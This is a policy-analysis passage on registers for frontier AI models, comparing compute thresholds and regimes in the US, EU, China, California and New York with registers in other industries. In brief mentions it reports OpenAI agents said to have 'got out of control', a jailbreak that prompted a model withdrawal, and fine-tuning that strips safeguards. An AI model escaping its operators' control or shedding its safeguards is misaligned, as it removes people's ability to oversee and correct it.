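If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a rule that covered only the biggest spenders would miss many of the smaller developers who build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution to this problem. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own, and they favor spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

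A spending threshold would also become outdated. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that in two years, about $28 million of training compute could achieve what $1 billion achieves today, even if chips did not get cheaper. Salaries and the cost of failed experiments would not fall at the same rate, but the threshold would increasingly identify the companies leading the field rather than all those able to build something dangerous.

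### Adjusting and combining the rules

The obvious way to keep the threshold from becoming outdated is to lower it on a schedule. If it fell sixfold a year, it would go from 10^26 to about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. This would keep it matched to a fixed level of capability, but it would also cover many more developers, most of which get far less scrutiny today than Anthropic or OpenAI. McKernon and colleagues accept that their criteria would need constant revision but don't propose a timetable.

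They also combine several tests. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or had shown that it could make dangerous work in that field easier.

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and toxicology, biology, hacking, and AI that can copy or improve itself. Tarn 3 qualifies on compute alone. The 400-billion-parameter model above meets none of the first three conditions, but it would have to register if tests showed that it made hacking easier.

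The fourth condition partly answers Newsom's worry about small, specialised models. It could also cover models small enough to run at home. A model with 8 billion parameters, for example, needs only about 2 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. If ordinary coding models can now help with hacking, a great many of them might qualify.

In California, by contrast, most duties under SB 53 apply only when a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP and its developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. Legislators added the revenue test to spare small start-ups, and according to a California State Assembly analysis they raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' objections. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but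 a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything would escape the stricter duties. McKernon and colleagues' version, where meeting any one test is enough, is less likely to miss dangerous models but burdens small firms more.

Officials could also have the power to designate models that fall below the numerical thresholds. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above that threshold. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes in an annual report to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

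The California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. These criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of capability, because no one can be sure of a test score before the model exists. A power to designate models or companies would handle surprises better, but it would make the law less predictable and give companies someone to lobby.

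### Cases that fit no rule neatly

A compute threshold has to specify whether a company that modifies an existing model must count the compute used to train the original. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on medical notes, using 10^22 FLOP. The hospital has made a frontier model if the original compute counts, but it is ten thousand times below the American threshold if only its own training counts. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the changes took more than a third of the original compute. That would exempt the hospital, but also a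 hobbyist who removed the model's safeguards with a similar amount of training.

Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the count even less certain. Suppose Tarn uses Tarn 3 to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes another 9 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token instead of the six used in training. If both count, the total is 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. The small model would cross the threshold only if the law also counted the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Tarn 3.

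Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that a covered model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer could use to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is also covered, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. They would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. If US states gave different answers, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

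When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, pretraining took about 99 percent of the total compute. By 2025, observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5, though the two had about the same pretraining loss. A law can at least include reinforcement learning in the compute count, as California's does.

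The computation a model uses to answer a question is harder to account for. If the 400-billion-parameter model reasons for a million tokens before it replies, it uses about 8 × 10^17 operations, roughly 1/45,000,000 of its training compute. The extra reasoning can greatly improve the answer, and an OpenAI researcher has likened the approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. A developer could also have hundreds of small models work together. A figure for training compute would include none of this, and the customer, not the developer, may decide how long the model reasons.

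Some of the most capable models never reach customers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Model 2, an earlier unreleased model, scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

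McKernon and colleagues' register would omit all of these because it starts at public release. SB 53 goes somewhat further by giving large frontier developers a way to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A register of companies could require such summaries, and could cover a model that its developer used only to trade on financial markets. A register of models could instead require registration by first internal use, but officials would usually have to rely on the developer to tell them when that was.

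## Which governments already require something like registration?

China comes closest to the register that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, because a company there generally cannot offer a chatbot to the public until regulators accept its filing. The European Union requires developers to notify it of their largest models. The United States had a reporting requirement for less than fifteen months. In 2026 it forced two models off the market even though it had no register. California collects some documents from frontier developers and New York will start in 2027, but neither state will keep a list of models.

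| Regime | Who files, and with whom | When | What | What the public sees | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023–25 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with the Commerce Department | During planning and training | Training plans, security, red-team results | Nothing | Ask questions, but not delay a release |
| US voluntary framework, 2026 | Willing developers, with federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model | Nothing | Nothing under the framework itself |
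| EU notification | Providers of models with systemic risk, with the European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing they will | Evidence that the model qualifies | A list of models | Demand documents, test, order changes, fine, recall |
| EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, in an EU database | Before sale, once the rules apply | The system's provider, purpose and status | Most entries | Order corrections or withdrawal |
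| China's generative AI filing | Providers of public services, with the internet regulator | Before launch | Safety self-assessment and test questions | Service, company, date and filing number | Refuse the filing or stop the service |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the state emergency office | After incidents; about every three months for internal use | Incident reports and risk summaries | Safety frameworks and model reports on developers' websites | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
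| New York's disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, with the state's financial regulator | Every two years, from 2027 | Names, owners and contacts | A list of developers | Fine $1,000 a day |

### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. Any company training a model above 10^26 FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it was protected against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were, which McKernon and colleagues later thought too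 risky to record.

The order left the details to the department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a developer would notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would send back detailed questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect at most fifteen companies. Tarn, which planned Tarn 3 in January, would have sent its first notice by mid-April, about four months before it had to file under McKernon and colleagues' design. The bureau could have asked about the missing hacking test while there was still time to run one, but it could not have delayed the release.

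The bureau never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts. A year earlier, the White House had announced that it was compelling developers to report, but the reports were confidential, so outsiders do not know who filed or whether officials learned anything useful. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, so the early reports would mostly have described plans.

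This shows that a duty is weak when it rests on one president's order, because the next president can quickly end it. It is very little evidence about whether registers work.

### Europe's two-week notice

The EU's notification duty is part of the AI Act, so ending it would take new legislation. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that these are mostly models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will. Because a developer knows its compute budget before it starts training, Tarn would probably have to notify in January or early February. This would apply even if Tarn had no European office, as long as it meant to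 sell the model there.

The notice only has to contain the evidence that the model qualifies, though Tarn may add an argument that Tarn 3 is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the argument is weak, the Commission rejects it and the model stays in the category. If Tarn sends no notice, the Commission can still designate the model if it discovers it. After such a designation, a provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

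Under the Act, companies keep most of the information that McKernon and colleagues would put in a register. Providers must maintain technical documentation on matters such as architecture, compute and training data, and give it to the authorities on request. European officials should hear about a model much earlier than under the 2024 design, but they have to request this documentation to learn much about it.

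The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models started in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Until then it had to negotiate. According to PPC Land, the Commission confirmed only on 1 June 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that had come out in April. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

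The Commission now has far more power than the register's designers wanted for a registry office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to obtain documents, access a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so the biggest developers could face fines of hundreds of millions of euros.

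The Commission can also take a model off the market. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got out of control. Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This is among the simplest facts a register could record, although the Commission may have known it and preferred to keep quiet.

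Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The notices are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many required ones were never filed.

There is better evidence on a related duty, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 models should have had one. If that's right, about a third of the summaries were missing a few days after enforcement began. The group mostly gave the published summaries a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it collected data from, although the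 template calls for them.

Some of the faults would also cause problems in a register. Google published a single summary for a broad family of models even though it had trained them in significantly different ways, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that showed such differences. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group admits that this may be lawful if Sol is built on Luna, so its count of 20 depends partly on what counts as a separate model. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. A duty that legally applies to foreign companies may have little effect on them in practice, especially if they release open-weight models and have little European business to lose.

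The EU's other register is for uses of AI. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must enter the system and its purpose in an EU database before selling it. The public can read most entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control. A hiring tool built on Tarn 3 would appear there, but Tarn 3 itself would not appear merely because it was large.

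In late 2026 this database is still mostly a plan. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission had also proposed lighter registration for systems that do only low-risk tasks in a high-risk area.

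### China's filings

China has two registers, and their rules on timing differ. Since March 2022, companies whose online services can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register the algorithms those services use to recommend, rank or filter content. They must file within ten working days after the service starts, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment of its safety. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. In August 2022 it published its first list, of 30 algorithms, with short descriptions of how each worked but without the self-assessments.

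Chatbots face a stricter process. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion to complete a safety assessment as well as an algorithm filing. In practice, regulators set up a separate filing for such services. The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the material and passes it to the national office. An app that only connects to a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local procedure.

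By the end of 2024, China's national regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had recorded another 105 apps. The national total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These numbers are many times larger than the fifteen companies that American officials had expected to hear from. China's threshold is whether a service can influence the public, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

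For the self-assessment, companies follow a standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A company first checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of its training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them, and the model must answer 90 percent of those acceptably. Finally, it tests the model against the two refusal rates Hadfield and Clark cited, using at least 300 questions for each. On a set of 300, the model may make no more than 15 mistakes.

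On a single random draw of 300 questions, a model that would refuse only 93 percent of the whole bank still has roughly a one in ten chance of meeting the 95 percent threshold. The company also writes the questions, which probably matters more than the sampling error. If the questions are easy, a model that a hostile user could break in minutes would still pass.

The regulator also tests models itself. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were putting batches of their own questions to companies' models, many about politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and had taken months to pass.

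Chinese law calls this procedure *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, and has a different word for a permit. In practice, though, a company needs permission, because it has to wait for the regulator to accept its filing and may have to change its model first. Baidu began limited testing of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of companies.

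China's system is a poor test of the register that Hadfield and colleagues propose. It shows that a government can process hundreds of filings a year, but not that the filings help officials understand frontier models. The 31 risks mostly concern what a model might say, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates or breaches privacy. None of the pass rates measures whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in China, so a very capable model could stay off the register for as long as its developer kept it private.

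### Withdrawing a model without a register

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that revived early government access to frontier models, this time as a voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency leads a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

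The order counts the 30 days from the release to partners, which may come earlier than the public release. PPC Land and others described the period as 30 days before public release. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the order moved the review from the government's civilian standards office to its security agencies. The civilian office already ran voluntary tests. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models to that office since 2024.

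A developer in this scheme hands over the model itself, so officials may find an ability that the developer missed and could not have reported on a form. But developers choose which models to submit, and the benchmark covers only hacking. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the benchmark as groundwork for a future mandatory scheme. The order itself could not authorize one, because section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

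Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but *The Many Open Questions…* (Conner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to withdraw both models and did not restore them until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The department did not base its decision on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

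The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this theory fits a chatbot badly, because the department has said that potential access to information is not the same as releasing it. The department might have relied on a specific control for model weights, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that created one. Just Security had earlier predicted that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without support in statute. That may be right about a formal scheme, but Anthropic's customers lost the models for nearly three weeks even though no formal scheme existed.

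OpenAI was next to release a major model. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System…* (2026) that the two cases together amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the political right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

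"Licensing" may be the wrong word, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner still could not establish which models it covered or who had access to it. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but worries that a president could use secret rules to favour one company, or to give the latest models to his own party before an election. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which seems more accurate.

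A register would not have prevented the June decision, but it might have given officials better information to base it on, such as the developer's test results and its record of attacks on the safeguards. It would also have required Congress to decide who could suspend a model and on what grounds.

### What California and New York collect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires developers to publish information. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must post a report on its website giving the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework for managing these risks and review it every year. Developers may remove trade secrets and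 security details from what they publish, but they must give a reason.

The state itself receives less information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Tarn could release Tarn 3 without telling the office anything, provided that it posted its report and had no critical safety incident to report.

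SB 53 is therefore not a register, because the state doesn't number or list models and nobody has to check for an entry before using one. An outsider may still learn more about Tarn 3 from its website than from McKernon and colleagues' register, which would keep nearly everything confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks what they disclose.

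New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the Californian law, with some stricter terms. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a court can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The disclosure statements due from January 2027 will create a register of companies only. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive them, so New York will at least have staff whose job is to deal with these developers.

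There is little to report on compliance with either law. New York's duties have not begun. In California, the incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, though from January 2027 the emergency office is due to publish anonymised accounts of the incidents. The published documents have already led to one dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI had published a framework voluntarily since 2023, but SB 53 made following it a legal duty, so the group could accuse the company of breaking the law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied, and settling the dispute would take someone with the power to inspect the company.

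## What have registers in other industries achieved?

AI registers are too new to have much of a track record, so their supporters point to older registers in other industries. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues compared their proposal with the registration of corporations, securities brokers, companies that handle nuclear material and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues added food factories, medical devices and Europe's chemicals register. They argue that registration is often the first step towards legal action, because a registered company must name someone who can accept court papers on its behalf.

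These examples show that governments favor registers, but they don't show that the registers work. The registers also vary greatly in strictness. The table describes four of the main precedents and a fifth, for clinical trials, where researchers have measured compliance most thoroughly.

| Register | Who files, and when | What they file | Who can read it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities | Companies selling shares or bonds to the public, before the sale | Business, risks, managers, audited accounts | Everyone | Refunds to buyers, damages, fines, prison |
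| EU chemicals (REACH) | Makers and importers of at least one tonne a year, before sale | Properties, hazards, uses, likely exposure | Officials; the public can read much of it | Ban on sale; fines that each country sets |
| US dangerous pathogens | Laboratories, before they obtain a listed pathogen or toxin | Building, agents, planned work, people with access | Officials | Suspension, loss of registration, fines, prosecution |
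| US medical devices | Makers and distributors, every year | Sites, devices, activities at each site | Mostly everyone | Seizure, court orders, refusal at the border |
| US clinical trials | Sponsors, near the start and again within a year of completion | Design, then results | Everyone | Fines above $10,000 a day |

### Securities: disclosure without approval

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can hold up the sale if the statement is incomplete or misleading, but it cannot block the sale because it thinks the shares are a bad investment. Sellers may not tell buyers that the SEC has approved the shares. Some US states did judge whether shares were a good investment, and in 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying Apple's first public shares because regulators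 thought them too risky.

Securities registration is the closest precedent for an AI register that requires companies to inform the government but not to get its permission. Much of its force comes from buyers, who can sue over false statements in a filing and demand their money back if the company should have registered the shares and didn't. Investors and journalists also have good reason to read the filings closely, at no cost to the SEC. They couldn't read a confidential register of AI models. And many of the people a model might harm, such as patients at a hospital that hackers attack with its help, would not be its customers.

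Public filing didn't stop Enron, an energy company, from hiding large debts in partnerships while its auditors approved the accounts. After Enron collapsed in December 2001, Senate investigators found that SEC staff had not reviewed any of its annual reports after the one for 1997. Congress then required the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.

Companies can also legally avoid registering securities, for example by selling only to wealthy or professional investors. The SEC estimated that exempt sales raised about 70 percent of new capital in 2019. An AI register with a high threshold could similarly miss a large part of its industry.

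### Chemicals: no data, no market

Under the EU's REACH law, a company must register any chemical that it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Larger quantities require more tests. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the register, calls the principle "no data, no market". Officials use the data to identify the most worrying substances, which they can restrict or can allow only with special permission. McKernon and colleagues hope that an AI register would help governments write later rules in much the same way.

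The agency first checks only that a file is complete. It reviews the quality of the studies later, and only for some files, so a company can get its registration number even if its studies are poor.

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) assessed the quality of 2,053 files, all for chemicals registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. The researchers worked at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, and the European agency helped them search its database. They first checked whether the company had supplied the standard test for each of eight topics, including genetic damage, harm to unborn children and toxicity to wildlife. Companies may instead give a reason for omitting a test or offer substitute evidence, so the researchers then examined these justifications in a random sample of 500 files.

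In this sample, 45 percent of the entries met the requirements and 24 percent did not. The researchers could not judge the other 31 percent without a deeper investigation. Entries on toxicity to wildlife failed most often, at 46 percent. Each file has one entry per topic, so at least 46 percent of the files had a deficient entry. The true share could be much higher, because other files may have failed on other topics, and because the researchers mostly checked whether a justification met the formal rules, not whether its science was sound. But their criteria differed from the agency's legal checks, so a file that failed was not necessarily illegal.

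*REACH Compliance*, an earlier study for Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), screened files on chemicals made in larger quantities and found only one that met the requirements on every topic. About 58 percent of the files fell short, and the study reached no firm conclusion on the other 42 percent.

Companies often avoid a new test by citing results for a similar chemical. Oertel and colleagues accepted 61 percent of these arguments, rejected 17 percent and could not decide on the rest. Tarn might want to do the same for a new model in the Tarn 3 family by citing tests on an older one. Its argument would probably be weaker, since a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

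### Pathogens: a register that is really a licence

Two US government departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that hold any of several dozen pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. According to the program's annual report for 2024, a laboratory must describe its building and planned work and list everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit to verify the application, and the FBI checks each person's record. The laboratory gets a certificate only after these checks, and must normally renew it every three years.

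At the end of 2024 the register covered 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people. Officials refused access to 18 other people during the year. They carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers of pathogens or toxins, each of which needed permission in advance. They can therefore find out quickly who holds a particular agent, and where. They can also suspend all or part of a laboratory's registration, but suspended none in 2024.

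McKernon and colleagues cite this programme as a precedent for their proposed register, which would include no licensing requirements. But the programme is a form of licensing, because a laboratory cannot start work until officials approve it, so we can learn little from its record about a register that cannot refuse anyone. Approval can also be very slow, and one application that officials approved in 2024 had arrived in 2019. A 2010 presidential order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, noted concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research.

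The programme's safety record looks good. Since 2003, no laboratory worker has died from working with these agents in a regulated laboratory, and there are no reported cases of illness among the public. But nobody knows how many deaths or illnesses there would have been without the register.

Its gaps are easier to identify. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, mostly incidents that might have exposed staff, and 190 of the reports came from unregistered laboratories, typically clinical or diagnostic ones that learn only afterwards what was in a sample. A developer below the threshold for an AI register could be in a similar position if its model turned out to have a dangerous ability that the developer had not looked for. Vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, went unregistered because no one knew about them until a government scientist found them in a storage room in Maryland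 in 2014.

Registered laboratories can also hide accidents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while working in a registered laboratory, and the university did not report it. Officials learned of the infection a year later, after an activist group obtained the university's records. They suspended work with listed agents at the university, which later paid a $1 million penalty.

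### Medical devices: an address book

Device registration is much lighter. Most makers and distributors must register every year, as FDA's *Device Registration and Listing* explains, and most must also list their devices. According to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a domestic company must register within 30 days after a device goes on sale, and a foreign one before its first export to the United States. Riskier devices still need clearance or approval, which NIH's *FDA CDRH Registration and Listing Requirements* (2023) tells innovators to obtain before they register. The fee for the year that began in October 2026 is $13,785, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

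MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, lists the main uses of the register as planning inspections, responding to emergencies and tracking the supply chain. Officials need more than a factory's address, however, to find the patients who have a faulty implant. McKernon and colleagues describe a separate database that gives each version of a device a unique identifier, and another that collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. An AI register would similarly be more useful after an accident if incident reports had to name the exact version of the model.

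The device register has had two problems that could easily recur with AI. The first is a shortage of inspectors. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FDA officials estimated they inspected foreign makers of medium-risk devices about once every 27 years. The FDA rarely visited these factories even though it knew where many of them were.

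Buyers also mistake registration for approval. In 2021 the FDA wrote to 25 companies that were selling official-looking "registration certificates" to device makers, because buyers might take the certificates as proof of FDA approval. The 2024 design for an AI register would give Tarn a genuine digital certificate to display. Customers might well take it as a sign that Tarn 3 was safe, though it would show only that Tarn had filed a form.

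### Clinical trials: a duty that many ignored

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing the main measurements. Otherwise a company or university could publish its successful trials but not its failures, which would make treatments look better than they are. People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until a detailed rule settled the question in 2017.

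In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured how often sponsors followed the rule. They downloaded the entire register, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019, and used the rule's criteria to identify those with results due. They excluded doubtful cases and 666 trials with official permission to delay. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9 percent) on time and 2,686 (63.8 percent) when late reports are included. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

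The study checked whether sponsors filed results but did not examine the quality of those results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had fined anyone.

After adjustment for other differences, trials with industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting results on time as trials run by universities and other non-government bodies. The US government did worst, reporting results on time for 31.4 percent of its own trials. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who work on FDA rules, blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. This is mildly encouraging for an AI register, because most frontier developers are large companies that can afford to employ someone to file on time.

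Reporting may have improved since. FDA (2026) figures show no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that the law very probably covers, compared with about 36 percent in the 2019 study, although the two analyses selected trials differently. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists no fine in any of the eight cases. The threat of a large fine evidently did not deter many sponsors, so New York's $1,000 a day for AI developers is unlikely to have much effect unless the state collects it.

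### Where AI models differ

An AI register could serve the most basic function of these registers, which is to tell officials who is responsible for a product and how to reach them. It would also have far fewer entries. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports that the European agency has reviewed 16,100 chemical files, or 23.5 percent of the total, which implies nearly 70,000 files in all. American officials expected their planned reporting rule for frontier AI to affect at most fifteen companies. Even if each company registered several models a year, a small staff could read every entry.

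The biggest difference is that AI models are easy to copy. The pathogen programme works partly because anthrax is a physical thing that someone has to grow, store and ship. Officials could review all 231 approved transfers in 2024 one by one. Downloads of an open-weight model need no such approval, and nobody can recall the copies. But a model that stays on the developer's computers is easier to recall than a physical product. Tarn could switch off Tarn 3 for all its customers at once, while a device maker has to track down every faulty implant.

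Models also change after release. A study of a chemical's toxicity stays relevant as long as companies sell the same chemical, whereas a safety test on Tarn 3 in July may not apply to the version that customers use in October. Other registers cope with change. Listed companies file quarterly reports and must announce major events within days, and the pathogen programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four per organisation. A similar workload would be manageable for fifteen AI developers, provided they recognised which changes mattered. That is harder for a developer, which may not know that an update has made its model better at hacking, than for a laboratory that has added a room or a virus.

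A model's uses are even harder to register. A device maker states what its product is for, and a chemical company can describe the main ways people will be exposed to a substance. Tarn could accurately write "general assistant" on its form, but officials would learn almost nothing from it. The FBI also couldn't check everyone with access to a popular chatbot, as it checks the 8,902 people who may handle listed pathogens.

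Finally, Oertel and colleagues could compare each chemical file with toxicology's standard tests, but they still could not reach a verdict on nearly a third of the entries. Officials reading Tarn's safety results would have much less to compare them with.

### When registers worked

Nobody has compared any of these industries with a similar one that had no register, so it is hard to say how much safer the registers made them. The evidence on what makes companies file properly is better.

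Companies usually supply missing information when officials check their files and ask for it. BfR's *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH* reports that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked 1,780 chemical files over more than ten years and found most of them deficient. In 1,235 of the 1,442 evaluations it had finished, or 86 percent, the company ended up providing acceptable information. *ECHA's annual evaluation report published* mentions 44 cases in which companies did not comply with the agency's decisions. In 30 of those, they supplied the data after national enforcement authorities stepped in. But the agency was required to check only 5 percent of files until 2019, when the target rose to 20 percent (JD Supra, 2024).

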